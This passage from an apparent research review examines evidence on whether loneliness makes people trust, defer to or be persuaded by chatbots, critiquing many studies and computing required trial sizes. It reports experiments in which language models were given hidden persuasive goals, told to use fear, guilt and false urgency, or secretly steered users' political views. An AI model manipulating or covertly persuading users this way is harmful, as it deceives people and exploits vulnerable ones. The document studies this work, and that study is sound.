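*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these qualities separately. Each of the 115 participants had 18 short interactions with a chatbot on a single topic: biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half the participants, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was. For the others, they varied two kinds of empathy: understanding the user's feelings and appearing to share them. Each quality had three levels, and participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The table gives the change in ratings from the lowest level to the highest.

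| Quality raised | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | no significant change | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Understanding the user's feelings | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +0.49 | no significant change |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust but no detectable effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Sharing feelings, the quality closest to experience, made the chatbot seem more human but did not make people trust it more. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people trust a chatbot because it seems human.

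Instructions to show more understanding may have increased trust by making the chatbot seem more capable, which would weaken the result's support for one step of the argument. They raised participants' ratings of its competence by 0.80 points, but ratings of how well it understood feelings by only 0.31. Personal topics made the chatbot seem more human than factual ones did, but made no difference to trust. The participants were mostly young (average age 21), and the researchers excluded people with psychiatric disorders, so the sample probably contained few of the users who cause most concern.

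Lee and Hahn's results are more favourable to the argument, at least for comfort. Some of their participants only answered Allen's questions, while others also received either advice or expressions of empathy and encouragement. Among participants who explained the cartoon without mentioning thoughts or feelings, those who received empathy rated Allen's messages less effective than those who only answered questions (3.2 against 4.6 out of 7). Among participants who did mention thoughts or feelings, both groups gave 4.5. There was no such pattern for advice. People who see a mind in a chatbot may therefore accept sympathy from it that others find insincere.

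Participants who said Allen had some kind of mind also rated its messages as more effective (5.1 versus 3.9). But they made both judgments after the conversation, so those who found Allen helpful may have credited it with a mind for that reason. Lee and Hahn did not record whether anyone acted on the advice. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 473 Chinese students, did not record this either. Students who saw their usual AI tool as more human-like tended to like it more and feel more supported by it. Those feelings are relevant to whether the tool seems well-meaning, but the survey did not measure trust.

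Some of a chatbot's attempts to sound caring reduce people's trust in it. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them the chatbot showed one of 13 companion-like behaviours, such as describing its emotions, mentioning a sister or calling the user "my darling". Two samples, one of 628 Americans and one of 3,646 people in four countries, read some of the conversations and rated the chatbots. Companion-like behaviour slightly lowered cognitive trust, or willingness to rely on the chatbot for information, in both samples (coefficients of −0.13 and −0.04). Affective trust, or willingness to be emotionally open with the chatbot, fell significantly only in the larger sample. Claiming a relationship with the user lowered both kinds of trust in both samples.

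In the American sample, cognitive trust fell significantly among women and older people but not among men or younger people. But when Anthis and colleagues compared the groups directly, they reported significant differences in how likeable and human-like the chatbots seemed, not in how much people trusted them.

These results have limited relevance to the argument because companion-like behaviour made the chatbots seem slightly less human. The raters were also reading other people's conversations, and "my darling" may put off a stranger but please someone who has chosen a companion app. The study is better evidence of how such chatbots look to outsiders than of how they affect the people who talk to them.

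### Whether closeness needs a human partner

Perhaps deference depends on whether the user feels close to the chatbot, whatever they believe about its mind. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied feelings of closeness in 492 German university students. For about 15 minutes, each student and a partner exchanged written answers to questions designed to make strangers feel close. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, either by another student or by Google's PaLM 2 model writing as a fictional student. Participants then chose one of nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt.

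When the questions were personal and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. With small talk, participants did not feel closer to the AI than to the students.

Before other participants answered the personal questions, the researchers told them that their partner was an AI, which was true for only half of them. These participants felt less close to their partner (3.72) than people who believed they had a human partner (4.17), and they wrote shorter answers. Their closeness still rose by about one point on the scale during the exchange.

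The study's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is more than the data show. The researchers directly tested whether the label changed the AI's advantage over the real students and found no significant effect (p = 0.155). The advantage may disappear or only shrink when people know they are talking to an AI.

Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but 47 per cent of participants gave their partner the maximum amount. With so many people giving the maximum, the game could not distinguish between the groups, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. The study therefore shows that people can quickly come to feel close to an AI, but it does not show that this closeness makes them trust it or follow its advice.

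### What people do when something is at stake

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did get a usable result from such a game in their second experiment, in which 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of a chatbot. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, varied its reply speed, used informal language, and was warm and curious about the user. The least human-like had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI, with real rewards depending on the outcome.

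People rated the human-like version 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale, but they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out a difference larger than 0.2 in either direction. Trust may have stayed the same because the human-like design did not change ratings of competence or intelligence. It did not raise ratings of consciousness either, so the experiment shows little about what happens when people come to believe that a chatbot can feel. People did write more to the human-like version (by 0.25 standard deviations), so human-like design might increase influence by prolonging conversations, even if it does not increase trust.

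The averages may hide differences between groups. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like version, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that had the human-like appearance but not the warmth. These comparisons were exploratory, with about 100 people in each condition. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues list lonely people among the groups that future research should test.

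Colombatto and colleagues measured how often people take an AI's advice, which is different from entrusting points to it. Their 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and after each answer they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. The choices came from earlier participants, who were right about 62 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the participants themselves. When the advice contradicted their answer, people switched 58 per cent of the time, and their overall accuracy did not improve. Because the advice came without reasons, switching is a fairly pure measure of deference.

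People switched about 3 percentage points more often for each extra 10 points of competence they attributed to ChatGPT. Those who attributed more experience to it switched somewhat less, though this link was weaker. Attributed consciousness had a correlation of −0.10 with switching, and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relationship. Yet people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). If the researchers had relied on that question alone, they would have concluded that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people more willing to follow it.

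Colombatto and colleagues measured these attributions but did not manipulate them, so they cannot conclude that believing in ChatGPT's competence caused people to switch. The questions were also purely factual, and they acknowledge that attributing a capacity for emotion to a chatbot may matter more for advice about relationships or mental health.

### Trust as the route to persuasion

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked whether warmth changes decisions by first increasing trust. They gave 407 British adults a fictional problem about a city's flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, before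 answering both questions again. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some added warmth through greetings, praise and emojis, some tailored their explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and some did both.

With each version of the assistant, between 54 and 60 per cent of participants who had first approved the budget changed their minds. The plain version lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made the drop about 7 points smaller, while a version with both lowered confidence about as much as the plain one.

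People with more competent trust, meaning confidence in the assistant's ability, lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. People with more emotional trust, meaning comfort in relying on the assistant, lost less confidence in the experts. But neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed either kind of trust, and their estimated effects through trust were close to zero.

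The analysis compared people with the same level of competent trust, so the negative result for emotional trust describes people who felt more comfortable with the assistant than their view of its ability would predict. Because the two kinds of trust overlapped heavily, with a correlation of about 0.77, the result does not mean that emotional trust protects people in general. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the decision, so people who had already changed their minds may have rated the assistant as more competent to justify the change.

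The experiment does not isolate deference either. Yazan and colleagues count a switch to rejection as reliance on the AI, but the assistant gave arguments, and some participants may have switched because they found them convincing. The experts' view also came first, and the experts could not reply.

### What this means for lonely users

The one study that measured both attributed feeling and deference found that people who saw more feeling in a chatbot tended to defer to it less, though the relationship was weak. So even if lonely people see more feeling in a chatbot, they won't necessarily defer to it more. Perceived competence is a more plausible cause of deference, but nothing in the theory of loneliness suggests that lonely people should see chatbots as more competent.

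Even if lonely users did rate ChatGPT as more competent, the effect on their deference might be small. Suppose that the loneliest sixth of users rated its competence a third of a standard deviation higher than other users did, the same gap that Liu and colleagues' survey implied for human-likeness. That would be about 8 points on Colombatto and colleagues' scale. If the relationship they found is causal, lonely users would accept contradictory advice about 61 per cent of the time instead of 58.

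Frequent users of companion apps were the participants in that study who most resembled the users of concern. They attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT than other participants did, but they followed its advice less. By the study's estimates, a daily user would switch about 14 percentage points less often than someone who had never used such an app. This result was exploratory, and most participants had never used these apps. It also concerns ChatGPT's advice about population sizes, and someone who ignores that advice might still listen closely to a Replika companion they have talked to every night for a year.

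Loneliness could also make people give more weight to another's apparent feelings when deciding whom to trust. Lonely users might then defer more to a chatbot that seems to care, even if they attributed no more feeling to it than other users did. None of these studies reports testing this. A suitable experiment would recruit enough very lonely people to compare with others, vary how much the chatbot appears to feel while holding its competence constant, and record whether participants follow its advice on a personal decision.

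## Whether lonely people are easier to persuade

Loneliness could make people easier to persuade even if it didn't affect how much they see a chatbot as having a mind. A lonely person might agree with a chatbot for company, or have nobody else to check its claims with. Psychologists have long studied how exclusion changes people's response to human influence, and their theories make opposite predictions. People who want to belong might go along with others to win acceptance. But loneliness might also make people wary and more resistant to influence than others.

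### Influence by other people

The evidence for compliance comes mainly from experiments on ostracism, or being ignored or excluded. Researchers often use an on-screen game of catch in which the other players, secretly controlled by a computer, stop throwing the ball to the participant. In *Cyberostracism* (2000), Williams, Cheung and Choi found that people who were thrown the ball less felt worse and had a weaker sense of belonging. In their second study, ostracised participants conformed more on a later task. Carter-Sowell, Chen and Williams found in *Ostracism Increases Social Susceptibility* (2008) that ostracised people were also more likely to comply with a request. In *Orders to Shoot (a Camera)* (2014), Riva and colleagues ordered participants to go out into the cold and take a series of photographs, and those they had ostracised obeyed more.

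These experiments agree with one another, but they differ from the situation of a lonely person using a chatbot. Being left out of a game for a few minutes is different from being lonely for years, and Saporta and colleagues found that chronically lonely people keep more distance from others. Conforming, complying and obeying are also public behaviors, and people can do all three without changing their minds.

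An ostracised person may go along with a group to be accepted by it. That motive may not carry over to chatbots, because most stay polite whether or not the user agrees with them. A companion app that acts hurt when the user disagrees might bring the motive back.

The argument that lonely people would be wary of AI is based on how they treat others face to face. In *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, Zou and Huang (2026) review earlier research linking loneliness to vigilance towards social threats, distrust and withdrawal. They reconcile the two predictions by arguing that wariness matters most when rejection is possible. Excluded people may be keen to connect with someone new who is unlikely to reject them, and a character on a screen cannot reject anyone. On this view, a lonely man might distrust a salesman at his door but still warm to an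 AI character that recommends the same product.

One plausible explanation is that lonely people resist influence when they fear rejection and comply when they feel safe. But this can explain almost any result if researchers infer how people felt from whether they complied. A proper test would vary the risk of rejection while keeping the message the same.

Some evidence comes from research on fraud, a harmful form of persuasion. In *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?*, Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson (2013) analysed a survey of about 4,400 older Americans. Among those who were most depressed and whose social needs were least satisfied, 14 per cent had experienced fraud, compared with 4.1 per cent of the rest. But this comparison combines depression with unmet social needs, so it does not isolate the effect of loneliness. Some of the gap may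 also arise because fraudsters can more easily reach people who are at home all day and welcome phone calls.

### The large trials of AI persuasion

The largest trials of AI persuasion were designed to compare chatbots rather than users. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from people who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and how far it tailored its arguments to the user. The chatbots that made the most factual claims in a conversation were the most persuasive, though the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to a user's demographic details or initial attitudes had only a small effect.

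In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points. These chatbots, too, persuaded people largely by presenting facts and evidence.

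Neither trial was designed to test whether lonely people are easier to persuade than others, but their findings about how chatbots persuade are relevant. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, it is not obvious why loneliness would matter much, since a lonely voter has no special reason to find a statistic about taxes convincing. Lonely people might still read more attentively, or have fewer friends to offer counter-arguments afterwards. The small effect of tailoring means that choosing arguments to suit each person adds little, but some people could still be much easier to persuade than others with the same arguments.

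Combining trials does not show whether lonely people are easier to persuade. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (a standardised difference of 0.02). The results varied widely between studies, so the paper tested whether the model, the topic, or the use of a conversation rather than a single message explained the variation. None was significant by itself. It did not test any trait of the participants. A meta-analysis of study averages is also poorly suited to testing loneliness, because every study includes both lonely and less lonely people, and the average hides any difference between them.

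### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Loneliness might matter more when a chatbot manipulates people than when it uses facts, since someone who dreads being left out could be more sensitive to guilt or social pressure. The Google DeepMind manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to measure such manipulation. It consisted of nine experiments, one for each combination of topic (public policy, finance or health) and country (the United Kingdom, the United States or India).

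About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In half of these conversations, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other half, they told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

The researchers also measured what people did afterwards. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements and could consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all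 fictitious.

The table compares the two versions of the model with the cards. "Instructed" means that the researchers had told the model to manipulate.

| | Strengthening a belief | Reversing a belief | Prompting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions led to more petition signatures, but not more donations |
| Finance | Both versions beat the cards, and the instructed version did best | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions led more people to stake their bonus, but not to ask for an adviser |
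| Health | The uninstructed version did worse than the cards | The instructed version beat the other version and the cards | No significant difference |

A second language model then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The first model used at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of its responses when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when not. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy, with no detectable advantage for the instructed one.

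Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that contained them. People were more likely to do so when the model cast doubt on their surroundings or disparaged some group of people. These correlations are hard to interpret, because the model may have used fear and guilt when somebody was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

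The study shows that an overall average can hide large differences between groups. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 were significant. Indian participants were more likely to act on the health and policy topics even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. Loneliness could produce a similar split, but the study breaks down its main results by topic, country and type of instruction, not by loneliness. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship, romance and the exploitation of vulnerable people for future study.

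Extra manipulation on policy issues had no overall effect, but some people could still have responded to it. If appeals to guilt attracted one sort of person and repelled another, the two reactions could cancel out. That would be an important finding for a study of loneliness, but detecting it would require separate results for each group.

### Following a chatbot's advice

A lonely person's trust in a chatbot probably matters more when the chatbot gives personal advice than when it argues about policy. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed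 the chatbot's advice.

In the comparison group, 59.5 per cent also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the difference of 16 percentage points is more informative than the higher figure alone. However, the advice could be as minor as a suggestion to grow tomatoes, and following that is very different from following advice about a marriage. Both figures also rely on people's own reports.

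Participants followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and 62 per cent of those who described their problem as very severe still reported following the advice. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate at which people followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The researchers judged 0.09 per cent of the model's messages potentially harmful, and their filter stopped these from reaching participants.

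The 16-point difference would be evidence about loneliness only if it were larger among lonely people, who might also follow more suggestions about hobbies. Even a larger difference would not show deference, since people may have acted on the chatbot's reasons.

A second Google DeepMind study included a task in which following the chatbot was a mistake. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant, and a third had no personal information.

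After the last conversation, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They could earn 10 cents for each physically possible use and another $2 if every use was possible. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, ten of which the researchers had classed as impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting how many of the impossible suggestions participants copied into their lists.

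Personalisation made no significant difference to it. People who had used the version with memory accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more of the possible uses, but this result was exploratory. The supposedly impossible uses include replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paperclip can do, so some participants may have lost marks for correct answers. Judging uses for a paperclip is also very different from deciding whether to take advice to leave a partner.

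The daily surveys are more relevant to someone who turns to a chatbot for company. Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and became more willing to act on its advice. Their willingness rose only slightly each day, by about 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than a friend (by 0.62 points) or an expert (by 0.66). Closeness and willingness rose together, but the researchers did not test whether one led to the other.

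In their opening questionnaire, Akbulut and colleagues asked about three signs of isolation: whether people lived alone, whether they often socialised and whether they preferred to stay at home. They did not include a loneliness scale or break down their results by any of the three. Even the answers about living alone would be a weak substitute for a loneliness scale, because isolation is only loosely related to loneliness.

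### Persuasion in ordinary use

In most of these trials, the researchers chose the topic and paid participants to discuss it. A companion app, or any other chatbot that people use for their own purposes, has to wait for the topic to come up or raise it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much difference this makes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

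Researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Everyone spent four weeks getting used to the service. One group then spent eight weeks with a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version could bring the subject up only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finances. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

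The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the proposal had been on a ballot, these shifts would have changed the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason is that the hidden arguments seldom appeared. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered one. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40 per cent of the group still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the average effect on the others was roughly 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6). That is about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so the hidden arguments were weak even when people saw them.

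A further test supports this reading. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was similarly instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. A chatbot can persuade people without announcing its purpose, but it helps if they spend a whole conversation on the subject.

For lonely users, exposure could matter as much as susceptibility, because somebody who talks to a chatbot for hours about their life gives it many more chances to influence them than somebody who asks it to plan a trip. The trial also shows that familiarity alone does not make people easy to persuade. Participants' trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first month, but the hidden arguments still had little effect. However, participants had joined a paid study that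 required at least ten conversations a week, and probably few felt as attached to the service as some people are to Replika.

### Which users change their minds

Some researchers have studied the traits of people who change their minds. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with one of four language models about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The researchers measured participants' trust in language models, enjoyment of effortful thinking, the five main personality traits, income difficulties and household size, but not loneliness.

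Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed these data in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. They found that people reported changing their opinions more if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable and extraverted, and enjoyed thinking more. A statistical model that combined people's traits, backgrounds and engagement explained 34 per cent of the variation in reported change.

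This profile does not look much like that of a lonely person. Lonely people tend to be less extraverted than others, so on that trait alone they should change their minds less. People who enjoy thinking may change their minds because they find some of the arguments good, in which case part of this "susceptibility" would be a willingness to be persuaded rationally. The link with trust fits the finding by Colombatto and colleagues that people defer more to a chatbot they think is competent, although trusting a chatbot is not the same as believing it is competent.

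The study cannot support the claim in its title that language models persuade "only" susceptible people. Every participant talked to a language model, so there was no comparison group. Participants also reported how much they thought their own opinion had changed, and an agreeable person may report more change simply to be agreeable. The models were told to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and keep to the subject, but they had no position to argue for, which is odd for a study of persuasion. Of the 2,644 people who registered, fewer than a third completed the study and passed the quality checks. If lonely people were especially likely to leave, or to stay, the remaining sample would misrepresent them.

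### Loneliness and AI salesmanship

Zou and Huang measured both loneliness and a persuasion outcome in a survey of 372 Chinese adults aged 65 or over. Participants answered three questions about loneliness, such as whether they lacked companionship. They then watched six one-minute videos from two accounts on WeChat, a Chinese social media app. The videos were labelled as AI-generated and told stories about a man called Jianguo and his son. After each story, Jianguo recommended nail clippers or tea, with a link to buy them.

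Lonelier participants were more likely to say they would buy the products. The correlation was 0.59, far larger than the 0.19 that Liu and colleagues found between loneliness and seeing a companion app as human-like. Zou and Huang explain the link by two reactions to the characters, social presence (the sense that a character is really there) and empathy with the character's feelings and situation. In their statistical model, people one standard deviation lonelier had a purchase intention 0.08 standard deviations higher through social presence and 0.11 higher through empathy.

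Perceived human-likeness played a smaller role. Its correlation with loneliness was only 0.24, and it had no significant link to purchase intention through empathy. If the rest of the model is right, lonely viewers warmed to Jianguo without necessarily finding him more lifelike. Loneliness would then lead to influence largely without the first link of the chain.

The survey does not show that loneliness made the videos more persuasive. Everyone surveyed watched them, so the data cannot separate any extra effect the videos had on lonely people from differences that would exist without the videos. Lonely people may shop more for comfort, or may have wanted tea anyway.

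The high scores are another reason for doubt. The average loneliness score was 3.94 out of 5, so most participants agreed that they lacked companionship or felt left out, whereas in most surveys people cluster near the bottom of a loneliness scale. The averages for all the other measures also fell between 3.7 and 4.0. Zou and Huang recruited people through online channels for older users, who may really have been unusually lonely. Or many participants may have agreed with almost everything, which would create correlations between unrelated questions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the questions about human-likeness were worded in the same way and correlated much less with loneliness.

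The outcome is also very different from a chatbot changing somebody's mind. Participants watched videos and could not talk to Jianguo. They said what they intended to buy, and the products were cheap. The survey is a good reason to run an experiment on lonely older people and AI salesmanship, but it has little value as an estimate of how much more easily an AI persuades them.

There is therefore little direct evidence on the question. The survey that measured loneliness had no comparison group, and the large trials with comparison groups report their main results as averages across all participants. The size and sign of b3 for loneliness remain unknown.

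### How large a trial would have to be

A persuasion trial large enough to measure an average effect is usually far too small to show whether the effect differs between groups. Adding a loneliness scale to the next trial would take a minute of each participant's time, but the trial would probably also need many more participants to show whether lonely people are easier to persuade.

Suppose that N people take part, half of them talk to a chatbot, and half of each group is lonely. Let σ be the standard deviation of the final belief ratings within each group. The average effect is the difference between two means, each from N/2 people. The moderation, b3, is the difference between two such differences, and it depends on four means from N/4 people each. The standard errors, which measure how far an estimate is likely to stray by chance, are:

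standard error of the average effect = 2σ/√N

standard error of b3 = 4σ/√N

The standard error of b3 is thus twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so if b3 is as large as the average effect, detecting it equally reliably takes four times as many people. If b3 is half as large, the standard error must be halved again, which takes another four times as many people, or 16 times in all.

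Suppose lonely people shift by 5 points and others by 3, for an average shift of 4 points. Many people would consider the 2-point difference important, since it is half the average shift. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a trial needs 784 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average shift at the usual significance level. It needs 12,544 people to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the groups.

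Both figures assume that half the sample is lonely. If only one person in six is, the lonely group's average is less certain because the group is smaller, so the required sample rises by a further 80 per cent, to about 22,600 people.

The worked example of the chain gives a similar result. Lonely users shifted by 6 points and others by 3, with an average of 3.5. With one lonely person in six and a standard deviation of 25 points, 1,600 people would be enough to detect the average shift, but detecting the difference between the two groups would take about 15,700. If that difference, b3, were only 1 point, as the weak link between loneliness and perceived human-likeness implied, the trial would need about 141,000 people, nearly twice the number of responses that Hackenburg and colleagues collected.

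The same arithmetic can be applied to existing designs by comparing the loneliest sixth of participants with everybody else. The last column gives how much larger the effect would have to be among the lonely group for researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, based on the uncertainty in the published average.

| Comparison | Average effect | Detectable extra effect |
|---|---|---|
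| One open conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.20 standard deviations |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.14 standard deviations |
| Reported following of advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | 16 percentage points | 23 percentage points |

Open persuasion has a strong enough effect that a trial of about 1,400 people could detect a large difference between lonely people and others, such as a shift of 0.53 standard deviations against 0.33. The other two comparisons could detect only implausibly large differences. In the trial of hidden persuasion, even if lonely people shifted three times as far as others, the difference would probably not be significant. A finding of "no significant difference by loneliness" from such a trial would therefore be almost no evidence that lonely people are no easier to persuade.

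Researchers can reduce the required sample by measuring beliefs before the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people that has nothing to do with the chatbot. If ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, the required sample falls by 64 per cent, from 12,544 people in the first example to about 4,500. Using the full range of loneliness scores also helps, because splitting people into two groups loses information.

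The most useful step is to recruit lonely people on purpose. The 4,500 participants would include about 2,250 lonely people, and if one person in six qualifies, researchers would have to screen about 13,500 people to find them. The screening survey would be short because the loneliness scale has only three questions, and the trial itself would be less than half the size of Google DeepMind's manipulation study.

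## Whether lonely people use chatbots more, and what use does to loneliness

Even if lonely people are no easier to sway in any one conversation, a chatbot could influence them more because they talk to it more. If loneliness leads people to use chatbots, and chatbots make them lonelier, then both use and loneliness would keep increasing. The studies that test this measured use, loneliness and well-being but, with one small exception, did not measure whether anybody took a chatbot's advice.

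### Whether loneliness leads people to chatbots

Lonely people seem to hold longer conversations with chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues trained a language model to find messages about loneliness in 3,201 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot launched in 2008. They confirmed such messages in 4.9 per cent of the conversations. Those conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest, and had about twice as many turns. But longer conversations also give people more chances to mention loneliness, so some of this gap would appear even if lonely users talked no longer than anyone else.

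The same researchers found that loneliness came up in 19.5 per cent of Replika's app reviews but only 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT's, which suggests that lonely people favour companion apps over general assistants.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. They measured the size of people's close social networks, which reflects social isolation rather than loneliness. People with smaller networks were more willing to share personal information with the chatbots and more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using them. The difference in companionship use was small, at about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation of network size, compared with 11.8 per cent of all participants who gave that reason. Network size had no detectable link with how intensively people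 used the app, though the survey covered only people who were already users.

### Following the same people for a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart, to see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent said they had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions.

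A study like this can separate the two directions with a pair of equations:

loneliness at the next survey = a × loneliness now + b × use now

use at the next survey = c × use now + d × loneliness now

Each equation also has an error term for everything else that affects the outcome. Because the first equation includes present loneliness, b shows whether heavier users became lonelier than lighter users who had started out equally lonely. Similarly, d shows whether lonelier people went on to use chatbots more than less lonely people who had used them equally. Researchers can also compare each person with their own average, so that lasting traits such as shyness cannot produce the result.

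Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated, or less socially connected, used chatbots more four months later. Their evidence on whether chatbot use increases loneliness was mixed. Increased use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not predict lower scores on the broader and more stable measure of social connection.

Chatbot use may make people feel more alone without making them less connected. But the difference could also come from noise in the single question, which might produce a small apparent effect that a more reliable measure would not. Suppose that chatbot use has no effect on loneliness, that use and true loneliness correlate at 0.2, and that true loneliness correlates at 0.8 from one survey to the next. If the question has a reliability of 0.6, controlling for people's answers accounts for only part of the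 differences in their true loneliness. Chatbot use still correlates with the rest, so b is about 0.05 instead of zero. With a reliability of 0.9, b falls below 0.02.

The equations also cannot rule out causes that change over time. A man whose health fails in January might start talking to a chatbot at once but not lose touch with his friends until May. His chatbot use would come before his loneliness without causing it. Folk and Dunn accounted for several life events, including moves, break-ups and new relationships, but an illness or a spell of depression could also affect both chatbot use and loneliness. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk describes the effects in both directions as small and similar in size, and warns against calling the pattern a "spiral".

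### Relief after a conversation

Experiments can show whether chatbot use affects loneliness, because researchers decide who talks to the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues assigned online workers to one of several 15-minute activities and asked them to rate their loneliness before and after. The table gives average ratings on a 100-point scale.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
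| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about 7 points, roughly as much as another person did. It clearly did better than doing nothing, partly because sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier. Whether it did better than YouTube is unclear. The fall was statistically significant only with the chatbot, but the published figures imply that the 3.7-point difference between the two falls could easily be chance (p of about 0.12). The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 37 in the YouTube group, because the researchers excluded about half of the recruits for failing a comprehension check. The results were similar when those people were included.

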